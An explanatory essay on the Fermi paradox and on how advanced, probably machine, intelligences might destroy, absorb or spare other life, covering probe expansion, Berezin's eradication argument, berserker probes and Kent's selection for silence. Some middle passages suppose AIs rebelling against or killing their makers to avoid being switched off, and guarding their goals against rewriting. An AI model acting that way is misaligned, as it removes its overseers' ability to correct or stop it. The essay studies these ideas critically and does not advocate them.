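# Whether advanced minds elsewhere in the universe would destroy, absorb or spare other intelligences

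## The silent sky and the agents that might cross it

Astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth, but astronomers, philosophers and game theorists have written a good deal about how such life would treat other minds across interstellar and intergalactic distances. The agents they consider are very capable and probably machines. They ask whether a distant advanced mind would destroy, absorb or leave alone any other life it found. They also ask whether such a mind should itself be afraid, given that even a very powerful agent cannot be sure that it has no rivals.

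Nobody has found an alien intelligence to study, so arguments about how one would behave rest on the silence of the sky, the physics of travel and signalling, and the incentives that almost any agent would face.

### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos. The Fermi paradox, as it is now called, is the conflict between the apparent ease of spreading through the Galaxy and the absence of any sign that anyone has done so. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio tell the story of the lunch in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, and add that people still disagree about exactly what Fermi meant. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) traces the puzzle to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who raised it decades before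 Fermi and credited others.

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. That is a ten-thousandth of the Galaxy's age of roughly ten billion years. Even at the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, about 17 kilometres a second, the trip would take less than two billion years.

A real expansion would stop along the way. If a probe took a century to fly ten light-years to the next star and another century to build its successor, ten thousand such hops would span the Galaxy in two million years. If building took ten thousand years per stop, the total would rise to about a hundred million years, still only one per cent of the Galaxy's age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, gives similar figures of a couple of million years at a tenth of light speed and perhaps twenty million at a hundredth.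 *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) contrasts this colonisation time with what the astrophysicist Michael Hart called "Fact A", the absence of aliens from the Solar System.

Only one civilisation needed to set out across space to break the silence, and Bostrom compares it to the single match that starts a fire. An explanation based on restraint or collapse therefore has to cover every civilisation that ever arose within range, including any that stayed at home for fifty thousand years and then changed its mind. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, sorts the possible answers into three groups, all compatible with the silence: humans are alone in the observable universe, others exist but humans have not observed them yet, or they are already here.

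### Probes that build probes

The shortest timescales depend on self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the concept of a universal constructor. Such a probe would land on a moon or asteroid, mine it, build copies of itself and launch them towards further stars. If each probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation outnumbers the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. The supply of probes would soon stop being a constraint, and the home world would have to build only the first few.

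*A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) estimates from simulations that exploring just a quarter of the Galaxy would take about 12 billion years with four probes that cannot copy themselves, and 3 billion with eight. A very large fleet of such probes could do about as well as self-replicating ones, and more safely, but someone would have to pay for it.

For replicators, the estimates Wiley (2011) collects in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* run from 4 million to 300 million years. Wiley then estimates how many probes should have arrived by now. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed, including colonies (10⁵ to 10¹⁰), by the fraction that launch such probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each one launches (one to ten), and the share of the Galaxy each mission reaches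 (at least a hundredth). The result is between a hundred and a hundred billion probes in the Solar System today, which he rightly calls absurd. At least one input must be badly wrong, and the first is the least secure because Wiley takes it from a survey of other people's guesses.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that the physicist Frank Tipler was wrong about the fraction of civilisations that would launch self-replicating probes. They thought no prudent civilisation would build machines whose mutant descendants might turn on their makers or convert the whole Galaxy into copies of themselves. Tipler had already proposed error checks that would make any faulty copy stillborn. Wiley adds a comparison with cancer: filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never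 develop a malignancy. The comparison is not very reassuring, since a runaway line of probes, unlike a tumour, would not die with its host. But Sagan and Newman's objection is also weak, because it has to hold for every builder, including careless ones.

Energy looks like less of an obstacle to interstellar probes than engineering. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates from ½mv² that a ten-kilogram probe at one per cent of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the sunlight that crosses a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. At a tenth of light speed it carries a hundred times more, which is still little energy for a society with industry in space. The calculation leaves out braking at the destination, and nobody knows whether a ten-kilogram probe can hold the equipment to start a factory.

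### Selection effects

Anyone who reasons from the silent sky, or from the history of life on Earth, has to allow for selection effects, which are biases in what observers see that come from where and when observers can exist. Bostrom (2000), in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*, gives the everyday example of motorway drivers, who often feel that the other lane is moving faster. He argues that they are right, though two researchers had attributed the feeling to illusion. Cars in a slow lane are closer together, so more drivers are in the slow lane than in the fast one. If two lanes carry the same number of cars per minute and one moves at half the speed, it holds twice as many cars, so two-thirds of all drivers are in the slower lane.

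The same reasoning applies to planets. Every observer comes from a place where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, so the fact that it happened here is no evidence that it happens often. The quiet of our own neighbourhood may also be biased evidence, because if another intelligence had taken over the Solar System a billion years ago, humans would probably not exist to observe it.

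### Light delay and differences in age

Information can't travel faster than light, and this limit affects every argument about encounters between distant intelligences. An observer a thousand light-years away who looks at Earth today sees it as it was in the eleventh century, and would wait two thousand years for a reply to a question. Whatever one side learns about the other's strength or intentions is therefore out of date when it arrives.

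Light delay also shortens the warning of an approach. If an expansion starts D light-years away and moves at a fraction v of light speed, its first light arrives after D years and its first probes after D/v years, which leaves D(1/v − 1) years of warning. From a thousand light-years away, the warning is 9,000 years at a tenth of light speed, 111 years at nine-tenths and ten years at 99 per cent. Turchin points out that nobody could see a wave moving at very nearly light speed before it struck.

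A difference in age that is small by cosmic standards can mean a vast difference in capability. Humans have had radio for little more than a century. If two planets formed together 4.5 billion years ago and their histories differed in pace by a tenth of one per cent, their civilisations would appear 4.5 million years apart. Rees and Livio allow that civilisations around stars older than the Sun could have a head start of a billion years or more.

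Sagan concluded that contact would be with someone far ahead of us, because humans could not detect anyone far behind. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) model this statistically in *Contact Inequality*. They assume that the lifetimes of civilisations follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, and that the chance of detecting a civilisation is proportional to its lifetime L. Weighting by L changes the density from e^(−L/τ)/τ to L·e^(−L/τ)/τ², so the mean lifetime of detected civilisations is 2τ, twice that of the whole population. A first contact is more likely than not to be with an older intelligence, provided that the model allows the average lifetime to range up to at least 2.7 times humanity's technological age. The only datum in the model is that humanity has lasted this long, so the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

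Age may also stop mattering at some point. If technology runs into physical limits, a civilisation that reached them a billion years ago might have little advantage over one that reached them a million years ago. The dangerous gap would be between a newcomer and any mature civilisation.

### Why the minds would probably be machines

If technology moves that fast, a biological species may not stay in charge of it for long. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, argues in *Looking for E.T.?* that a society able to contact the cosmos is at most a few hundred years from artificial intelligence. Live Science reports that he bases this on human history. Radio came around 1900 and the computer in 1945, and machine intelligence is apparently not far behind. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this the "short window observation" in Motherboard's *The dominant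 life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots*. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) says the most sophisticated civilisations will be "postbiological". She explains in Nautilus that she prefers this word to "artificial" because the line between biological and artificial is blurred, and a brain that nanotechnology had made superintelligent would also count.

Any intelligence we encounter is also more likely to be a machine because machines could last much longer. Rees and Livio suppose that machine intelligence, once established, might go on evolving for billions of years. If the biological phase of a technological society lasts five hundred years and the machine phase a billion, an encounter at a random moment would be with biological beings about once in two million times.

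Interstellar travel also favours machines over living crews. A living crew needs shielding, life support and a society that holds together for centuries. A machine can lie dormant, as Ivliev notes, and its makers can accept losing many of them. This argument seems stronger than Shostak and Schneider's because it doesn't depend on predicting when a species will build its successors. Theirs generalises from humans, a single species that has not yet completed that change. Neither argument establishes what the machines would want. Schneider allows that some might keep biological aims such as reproduction, and whether they would want to expand at all is a separate dispute.

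### Different aims, similar behaviour

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a mind far more intelligent than ours would not necessarily be kinder. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of that skill can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant mind could care only about calculating the digits of pi.

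A moral realist might answer that a mind that was clever enough would discover what is right and be moved by it. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. His thesis is about what is possible, not about how likely real minds are to have particular aims. For all anyone knows, their makers or their evolutionary past might make benevolence common.

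Yet minds with very different final aims may act alike to a large extent, because they share instrumental goals, things that an agent wants because they serve almost any final aim. The pi calculator has a reason to survive and to guard its goal, since it would add no more digits if it were destroyed and fewer if its goal were rewritten. It also has a reason to gather matter and energy, which it can turn into more hardware to speed up the work. Even distant resources may be worth pursuing, because the agent could bring in the matter of many star systems by building just one working self-replicating probe. An agent that aims to protect one small home planet also has a use for extra computers to plan the defence and extra material to build it.

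### Singletons

The reasoning is simplest for an agent with no competitors. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain. A singleton might be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or a population in which everybody follows the same self-enforcing moral code.

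Under this definition, the universe can contain many singletons if they are too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach. Whether an agent qualifies therefore depends partly on who else is within reach, which the agent may not know. A machine that had subdued every rival on its own planet could wrongly believe it was a singleton.

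Bostrom concedes that if a superintelligence is unsure whether others exist, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". A late starter, for instance, might find that others had already secured every resource within reach.

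## Destruction through indifference

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposes that the first life to achieve interstellar travel wipes out all its competitors as it expands, without intending to and perhaps without noticing. The paper is a preprint of a few pages with no equations. Berezin, a theoretical physicist at Russia's National Research University of Electronic Technology, posted it in March 2018, and other scientists had not yet reviewed it when Specktor described it for the general public in *Aliens Are Real, But Humans Will Probably Kill Them All*.

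### The anthill

Berezin begins with a narrow definition of life that does not require intelligence. Of seven traits (homeostasis, organisation, metabolism, growth, adaptation, responsiveness and reproduction), he keeps only growth and reproduction, which he regards as much the same thing, because they push life out of its original habitat and eventually into space. He says a civilisation that stops growing may still deserve moral treatment but has no bearing on the Fermi paradox.

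Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that the absence of probes means the absence of other civilisations. Berezin agrees and adds that the first expander "necessarily eradicates all competition to fuel its own expansion". He compares this expander to a construction crew that demolishes an anthill because it has no incentive to protect the ants. Even if the civilisation's members tried to be careful, their self-replicating probes probably would not.

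He writes very little about machines. His list of possible interstellar civilisations includes rogue AIs that have rebelled against their creators, along with biological organisms and planet-sized minds like the one in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. Later he says that one rogue AI could fill the whole supercluster with copies of itself and turn every solar system into a supercomputer, and that there is no use asking why it would. He doesn't mention instrumental goals, which would have supplied a motive, but his argument doesn't depend on one, since it would apply equally to a mindless spacefaring organism such as a mould.

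Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Life that reaches the stars keeps growing, and growth uses up matter and energy.
2. Expansion is fast compared with the gap between one civilisation's start and the next, so the first expander meets no equal.
3. At least one actor will expand without restraint, and nobody can prevent it.
4. An unrestrained expander destroys any life on the worlds it uses, or stops life from arising there.
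5. Humans exist, and the Sun and Earth are still intact.
6. Therefore humans are probably the first, and will probably do to others what nobody has done to them.

### Growth, speed and the one bad actor

Berezin's assumption of unending growth holds partly by definition, because he doesn't count anything that stops growing as life. The definition can't be used to estimate how many real species would qualify. He cites Isaac Asimov's calculation, published in 1971, that humanity would fill the observable universe in 4,200 years if it kept reproducing at the rate of the time, but he accepts that no species could keep that up. The growth rate of the human population has more than halved since 1971, although total energy use has kept rising.

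A year later, Berezin himself proposed a limit to growth in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019). He argues that the richest agent in a civilisation outgrows the others until it owns nearly everything, and that fear of theft leads it to store its wealth in a single sphere, the shape with the least surface to defend. The hoard eventually collapses into a black hole. This argument does not require humans to be first, and it does not cover civilisations that consist of a single agent. The collapse also looks easy to avoid, because dividing the hoard between two equal spheres would add only 26 per cent to the surface. The argument is hard to reconcile with his original paper, since a civilisation that collapses under its own wealth is unlikely to fill a supercluster.

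The claim that the first expander meets no equal is more secure, at least within one galaxy. Civilisations probably start millions of years apart, so the earlier one could finish crossing the Galaxy before the later one began. But Berezin gives a minimum of 500 million years for filling the supercluster, which leaves ample time for rivals to start elsewhere and occupy part of it.

Berezin defines A as the probability that life within a certain range of Earth becomes detectable from space, and B as the probability that several independent forms of life meet while they are expanding. He assumes that A and B are of similar size, but for rare, independent events they would not be. If the expected number of expanding civilisations in some region and period is 0.001, the chance of at least one is about one in a thousand, but the chance of two or more is about one in two million. The first expander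 would therefore almost never meet a competitor, which fits his argument, but there would also be almost no competitors for it to eradicate. Rarity alone would then explain the silence. Eradication adds to the explanation only if many civilisations would have arisen had the first one not prevented them.

The point about bad actors seems to me the best part of the argument.

 

Berezin compares the Galaxy to a commons, which a single greedy user can ruin for everyone. If each of a thousand civilisations independently had a one per cent chance of producing an unrestrained expander, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. This helps explain Berezin's remark that what matters is that a rogue AI *can* expand, since with enough independent chances one probably will.

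But the chances may not be independent, since a physical obstacle that keeps one civilisation at home would probably keep the others at home too. The arithmetic also supports a weaker conclusion about humanity, which is a single civilisation. Even with ten civilisations in the example, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no runaway at all. To predict confidently what humans would do, Berezin relies on social forces "far stronger than the free will of individuals". He thinks these forces, such as free-market capitalism, would drive a society outwards whatever moral progress it made. Specktor instead reads him as saying that humans would need such forces to stop themselves. On either reading, Berezin offers no evidence that the forces are so strong.

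### From indifference to destruction

An agent that does not value humans would destroy them only if it also had a use for their matter or energy and no sufficient reason to leave them alone. Builders flatten an anthill when it stands where they want to pour concrete, but most anthills survive because nobody wants to build on them.

An agent would destroy a living planet if it gained more by using the planet than all its reasons for sparing it were worth. Indifference removes one of those reasons, concern for the inhabitants for their own sake. The agent may still have others, such as curiosity or fear of a third party, and its indifference does not determine how much it would gain by using the planet.

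Bostrom's instrumental goals suggest that g is above zero for almost any agent that has already arrived. Such an agent could freeze Earth without touching it, by surrounding the Sun with collectors and taking all the light. It would lose very little energy by letting Earth's share through, so a very slight reason to do so might be enough, but with no reason it would take that light too.

Unlike an indifferent agent, a hostile one wants others dead whether or not it can use what they leave behind. A remote planet with nothing worth taking might be safe from an indifferent agent but not from machines built to exterminate. Sagan and Newman's prudent civilisations would pose a third kind of danger because, by Berezin's account, they would limit their own growth and try to destroy any life that did not do the same. A species that stayed small would have little to fear from them, but Berezin's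 expander would destroy it along with everyone else.

### Whether machines would expand

A machine that never leaves home would have no use for Earth. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio argue that machines would evolve without natural selection, which favors survival of the fittest, and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". They imagine that these electronic minds might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

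This shows at most that peaceful machines are possible. They would explain the silence only if practically all machines were peaceful. A motive to expand can also arise without natural selection. Bostrom's pi calculator never competed with anything, but it would still try to acquire more hardware.

The Earth scientist Craig Walton doubts that machines would escape natural selection. Selection requires variation, inheritance and some non-random difference in which variants survive. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Walton argues that an AI spread over many light-years would meet these conditions. Its distant parts could not keep one another up to date, and each would have to adapt to local materials and sources of energy, so they would diverge and begin to compete. He pictures a machine tree of life branching across the Galaxy. But he also says that an AI determined to avoid evolution could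 do so by not expanding. Selection among travelling machines can start only after some have set out, so it cannot explain why the first one would leave.

Walton's second objection is that an AI aggressive enough to eradicate its creators is unlikely to become completely non-expansionist afterwards. He calls the scenario contrived. This is less of a problem for Rees and Livio, who say that machines will overtake organic beings but not that they will kill them. It is a better reply to the proposal that AI is the "great filter", a barrier that cuts technological civilisations short, because its proponents still have to explain what happened to the AI. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a version of this proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett.

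The combination is odd but coherent. A machine with a modest aim might kill its makers because they could switch it off, and then find everything else it needed around its own star. Killing them would be a much smaller undertaking than settling the Galaxy. But it is hard to believe that AIs built by unrelated species would all have such modest aims. Walton prefers to explain the absence of such machines by supposing that they perish along with their makers, or that humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far.

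A commenter on his post questioned whether evolution favours expansion into space. The commenter argued that evolved creatures repeat what worked for their ancestors, none of whom gained anything by flying to the stars, and that animals move into places much like the ones they left, which they would not find in space. This objection works well for biological life but less well for machines, which need neither air nor soil, although nobody has yet built a machine that can maintain and copy itself in space.

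### Living worlds as sources of information

William Lane also expects advanced civilisations to stay mostly at home, for reasons that don't depend on how their minds evolved. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane starts from the same instrumental goals as Bostrom, self-preservation and resources, and asks what they would mean for a very advanced society. It would have abundant energy, efficient recycling and a stable population. Hauling goods between stars would take more resources than making them at home. Sending information takes far fewer, so Lane concludes that information is what such a society would want from other worlds.

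If he is right, g falls and r rises. A living planet would hold results that no laboratory elsewhere had produced, even if its inhabitants were backward by the visitors' standards. Lane's example is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his clothes. On a planet without hooked seeds, perhaps nobody would have thought of it. Art and history might interest the visitors too, and the record of how one society developed could help them predict how others would behave. Lane calls such a planet a "producing well", which would keep yielding new information for thousands of years.

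His answer to the worry that a visitor might record everything and then dismantle the planet depends on how much the visitor could work out for itself. A visitor able to simulate a whole biosphere from a detailed scan might learn little more from keeping the original.

A larger gap in Lane's case against colonies is that the resources needed to transport matter are relevant only if the agent wants to bring it home. An agent that wants more computation could build computers where the matter is and send back the results, which by Lane's reasoning would take few resources. In reply to a related argument, Lane says that home societies have never paid for large colonial programmes purely for the colonists' benefit. But a machine that cared about the total amount of computing would benefit from every new computer, however far away.

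Lane also thinks colonies would be dangerous to their founders. Discovering one would probably reveal the others, and colonies hundreds or thousands of light-years apart would diverge until they feared one another. Walton starts from the same divergence and concludes that expanding machines would evolve even if they did not want to, whereas Lane sees it as a reason for a careful civilisation not to found colonies at all. Yet the civilisation he describes would still send self-replicating probes throughout the Galaxy, over about five million years at one per cent of light speed, to look for threats and gather information. Some would have the authority to act without orders from home. By the same reasoning, distance could also turn armed probes into rivals.

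The value of information would also not protect a technological species for long. The probes would study a planet secretly while it remained harmless, then destroy its civilisation once its science and technology had advanced too far. Lane thinks rapid progress in AI brings that moment closer. His watchers are not indifferent in Berezin's sense, because they value what a planet produces and fear what it might become.

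### First, or merely unvisited

Berezin explains Earth's survival as a selection effect. If the first civilisation to expand eradicates all others, only one that escaped this fate can look up at an untouched sky. He concludes that humans are the first to arrive and will most likely be the last to leave, a future he describes as "even worse than extinction".

The selection effect explains why nobody observes their own eradication, but it does not show that humans came first. Another civilisation may already have set out but not yet reached us. Expansion may also leave large gaps. *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* suggests that Earth lies in a huge, thinly inhabited part of the Galaxy, and compares this region to Amazonia.

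The stars near us would then be empty too, and we could not tell from their quiet whether the rest of the Galaxy was settled. Others have made statistical arguments that humans are early, but Berezin does not.

It would also be surprising if humans were the founders of a vast civilisation, because nearly all its members would live after its expansion and people alive today would be among the few who lived before it. The cosmologist Ken Olum raised a general form of this problem, and *Too Early?* examines it alongside the Fermi paradox. One of Olum's possible answers is that large civilisations may contain few individuals. A supercluster occupied by a single rogue AI would be an example. However, philosophers disagree about whether people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives in their civilisation.

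The silent sky is evidence against unrestrained, visible expanders being common and old enough to have reached us. It cannot confirm Berezin's account, and it does little to help us choose between that account and others that also predict a silent sky. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, find that, once we allow for how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Galaxy or even in the observable universe. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, favours the explanation that there are a modest number of civilisations with limited technology. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2023), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, think that other civilisations are either extremely rare or deliberately hiding, and that further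 exploration might settle which within half a century.

An empty sky is even less useful as evidence about motives. If astronomers found a galaxy converted entirely into machinery, they would know that at least one civilisation expands, but not whether anyone else had lived there or whether the builders had noticed. They would learn more from finding inhabited planets intact within an ancient expanding civilisation's territory, which would refute the claim that expansion necessarily eradicates other life. Berezin says he hopes he is wrong, and that the only way to find out is to keep exploring and searching.

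## Probes built to hunt, and the selection of silent prey

Berezin's expander destroys other life without meaning to, but the American science-fiction writer Fred Saberhagen imagined machines that do it on purpose. In the series he began in 1963, an interstellar war between two alien races leaves behind a fleet of intelligent doomsday weapons called Berserkers, which try to destroy all life. Their largest bases, the size of asteroids, can manufacture more of them. Writers on the Fermi paradox borrowed the name for a self-replicating probe that seeks out and destroys other life or technology. According to the berserker hypothesis, such probes have kept the Galaxy quiet.

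### One builder in ten thousand

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) reviewed the explanations for the missing aliens, including one called "deadly probes". In this scenario, a paranoid or xenophobic civilisation sends out a few machines, which copy themselves, spread and listen. When they pick up radio signals from a young civilisation, they go there and destroy it. The builders have nothing more to do after the first launch, so the killing can go on long after they have died out.

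An online digest of Brin's paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, supposes that one civilisation in 10,000 is xenophobic enough to build such probes. As with Berezin's unrestrained expander, a single builder would be enough. But at that rate, the chance of finding any builder among a hundred civilisations would be only about one per cent, so the hypothesis is most plausible if intelligent life is common.

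The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of civilisations, multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions (the share of stars with planets, the share of planets that develop life, and so on) and then by the average lifespan of a technological society. Without berserkers, which are probes built to hunt other civilisations, explaining the silence requires making some factor tiny or supposing that nobody travels. Berserkers would explain it by shortening the lifespan, without changing the other factors.

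Berserkers also satisfy Brin's rule of non-exclusiveness, which is to expect diversity unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Explanations based on restraint need such a mechanism, and berserkers supply one by killing the civilisations that behave differently. The digest calls the idea "consistent with all the facts and philosophical principles".

But berserkers must also be hard to see. They have to copy themselves often enough to cover the Galaxy, then stop before they turn whole asteroid belts into visible industry. A builder who planned an extermination might design them to do this, but an accident is less likely to produce such probes. Brin's *Xenology*, however, describes berserkers as something a civilisation might release by accident.

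In the closing passage of his paper, quoted in Science Frontiers, Brin offers an alternative to deadly probes, which he does not present as the explanation for the silence. He suggests that the silence might be like that of a nursery, where adults speak softly so as not to disturb a child.

### Why Earth is still here

Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and astronomers elsewhere with good enough telescopes could have read it as a sign of life. Machines built to kill all life, like Saberhagen's berserkers, would have had plenty of time to get here. The selection effect that Berezin relies on weakens this evidence against them but doesn't remove it. If life on a planet were usually destroyed early, observers would be more likely to find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved quickly than on one where it took four billion years.

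Brin's version avoids most of the difficulty because his probes respond to radio, which Earth has had for little more than a century. A builder who feared rivals might well have probes attack only planets that use radio, since few living planets may ever produce a rival and sterilising all of them would be a lot of work.

A hunter that is D light-years away and travels at a fraction v of light speed arrives D(1 + 1/v) years after the first broadcast. According to the digest, the television comedy *I Love Lucy* has already passed Tau Ceti, about 12 light-years away. If a hunter there had picked up the first episode, from 1951, and set out at a tenth of light speed, it would reach us in the early 2080s. At that speed, only hunters within about nine light-years could have arrived within a century of the first broadcasts, and only a handful of stars are that close.

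Our survival is therefore weak evidence against distant hunters. It is stronger evidence against a berserker in the Solar System, which would have detected us within hours. Yet Tipler's reasoning about ordinary probes suggests one should be here. It may be dormant, and a reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) suggests that an old probe might wake only every few thousand years to check its surroundings. That schedule would not suit a hunter, because a civilisation could go from its first radio to spaceflight between two checks.

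According to the digest, Brin also suggested that warring aliens might have caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. If they were trying to exterminate life on Earth, they failed, and nothing has come back to try again in the 66 million years since.

### Would anyone release them?

Sagan and Newman thought that no prudent civilisation would release self-replicating probes. Their second objection to Tipler gave their 1983 paper its title, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They said that concluding from the absence of probes that humans are alone treats Earth as special, against the Copernican principle that we should expect to be typical. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* traces Sagan's remark that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" to the same paper. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating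 probes are imminent*, judges that the debate had no clear winner.

The argument from prudence should apply even more strongly to berserkers. A builder would have to trust that armed machines would still recognise its home world and colonies as friendly after millions of years of copying, which would deter any careful civilisation. But Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that once technology is good enough, a few individuals could build a fleet illegally, whatever the rest of their civilisation had decided.

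Engineering might also make the machines safer. Universe Today describes a proposal by Ellery to use controls borrowed from biology to limit how many times a probe can replicate. Thirty-seven doublings are enough to outnumber the Galaxy's stars, so a limit of about forty doublings could in principle let a fleet cover the Galaxy and then stop. But the limit would have to survive the journey. A letter printed in *Physics Today* in 1982, and summarised by Science Frontiers, warned that radiation could alter the machines' programs and change their objectives. A single probe with a broken counter would keep replicating and outnumber all the others. A working limit would also help a builder of berserkers, because it would make them less dangerous to their makers and harder for anyone else to see.

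Another Centauri Dreams reader imagines a civilisation that hunts out of caution. It finds a harmless self-replicating probe in its system and decides that the probe's descendants will one day mutate into berserkers, so it builds hunters designed to mutate very slowly and sends them to destroy all such probes and whoever made them. The reader calls these hunters "quib-quibs", after the anti-berserker robots in a Saberhagen story. To a species that had just launched its first self-replicating probe, they would be no different from berserkers.

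### When probes eat probes

Copying errors could also lead the machines to prey on one another, a possibility that Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised in 2005. Forgan thinks cannibalism would probably be the most energy-efficient way to make a copy, because another probe already contains refined metal and finished parts. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how a large enough error might start this predation, by causing a line of probes to stop recognising the original design as "self" and treat it as raw material. If the predators destroyed enough of the explorers, humans might see none.

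Wiley doubts that predators could catch the explorers. The explorers move outwards at top speed, stopping only to replicate, and the predators have to stop to replicate too. Predators that stopped less often could overtake their prey in one direction but not in all directions at once. This argument is convincing while the explorers still have unexplored space to flee into, but that space runs out at the edge of the Galaxy.

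Forgan modelled what happens when predators and prey live around the same stars. He scattered 500 stars through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the Galactic centre, joined them into a network and let probes travel along the links. Around each star, the two populations follow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and their prey. With R for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, both in thousands, and with the traffic between stars left out, the equations are:

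dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

Prey copy themselves at rate b, and local resources can support K of them. Predators destroy prey at rate d, turn prey into new predators at rate e, and die at rate m. Forgan's basic case has K = 20, b = 0.6, d = 1.333 and e = m = 1, with time in millions of years.

Both populations stop changing when R = m/e and P = (b/d)(1 − R/K), which gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star. The predators keep prey at 5 per cent of the number each star could support, but about half a million prey remain across the network.

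Forgan's simulations started with probes at one star, and the populations oscillated before settling. When he cut the traffic between stars by a factor of a million, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the totals were much the same. When he let the copying rate vary from star to star, the totals kept oscillating, with a main period of nearly nine million years. Large numbers of prey survived in every run, and Forgan concluded that predation is "in effect not a solution at all". The 2022 paper criticises some of his assumptions but also finds that predators cannot resolve the paradox.

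The number of survivors depends on how efficiently Forgan assumed predators turn prey into more predators. If they were a thousand times more efficient, the same formula would leave one prey probe per star. With so few, the prey could die out by chance, and the predators would then starve. But even one probe per star would not explain why there is none here.

Predators that ate berserkers would probably not save anyone either, because they would leave plenty of berserkers alive. A change of purpose might do more, since a mutant that stopped hunting and put all its effort into copying itself would tend to outbreed the rest. Over millions of years, a fleet of quiet hunters might become more like Berezin's expander, which we would be more likely to see.

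### Kent's quiet survivors

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggests that competition between species could leave the Galaxy silent without anyone planning it. He supposes that life is fairly common, that species from different planets meet fairly often, and that these meetings often leave one side extinct or much reduced. Because inhabited planets are far apart and hard to find, the species that attract attention would be the ones that others attack. After enough time, most of the survivors would be inconspicuous.

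The quiet species don't have to work out that silence is safer, although Kent separately considers species that do. Some may "simply lack the wit, gumption, or interest" to advertise themselves. Others may take such unfamiliar forms that predators do not recognise them as alive. Kent also wonders whether the predators could be unintelligent organisms that evolved to home in on signs of life across interstellar space, though he isn't sure this is plausible.

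This selection can be quick by cosmic standards. If a galaxy starts with 99 loud civilisations for every quiet one, and predators eliminate one per cent of the remaining loud ones every thousand years, then after a million years quiet civilisations outnumber loud ones by about 230 to one.

Kent's mechanism is demanding, however, because new loud civilisations keep appearing. If one appears every 10,000 years and lasts 100,000 years on average, about ten will be loud at any time. To bring the average below one, predators have to silence each newcomer within about 10,000 years. Predators that travel at a tenth of light speed can do that only from within about 900 light-years, so they would need several thousand inconspicuous bases to cover the Galaxy.

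The mechanism also requires that predators cannot easily find living planets whose inhabitants keep quiet. Kent says an inhabited planet would be valuable because an advanced species might re-engineer the whole ecosystem for its own purposes. But a species that wanted ecosystems could have detected Earth's oxygen and come here long before anyone built a radio. Kent's argument is stronger if the predators want to remove competitors, since microbes would not compete with them.

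*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), like Lane, questions whether inhabited systems are worth raiding, since a civilisation that can recycle nearly everything aboard a starship could more safely do the same at home. Kent replies that great empires have taken an interest in small and unpromising territories because conquering them took so little effort. In Kent's example, conquering Earth might not justify sending a battle fleet, but it might make a holiday project for three bored alien undergraduates with borrowed laboratory equipment. The joke makes a fair point, since what matters is how much effort conquest would take for the least occupied member of an advanced society.

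Kent himself raises what may be the most serious difficulty, which is that an attack can expose the attacker. When a loud species suddenly goes quiet, observers elsewhere may guess that an attacker has arrived. The attacker could make it look as if the victims had destroyed themselves, but that story would become less believable after several neighbouring species had met the same end. If fear of exposure deterred every attacker, loud species would be safe and the selection for silence would stop.

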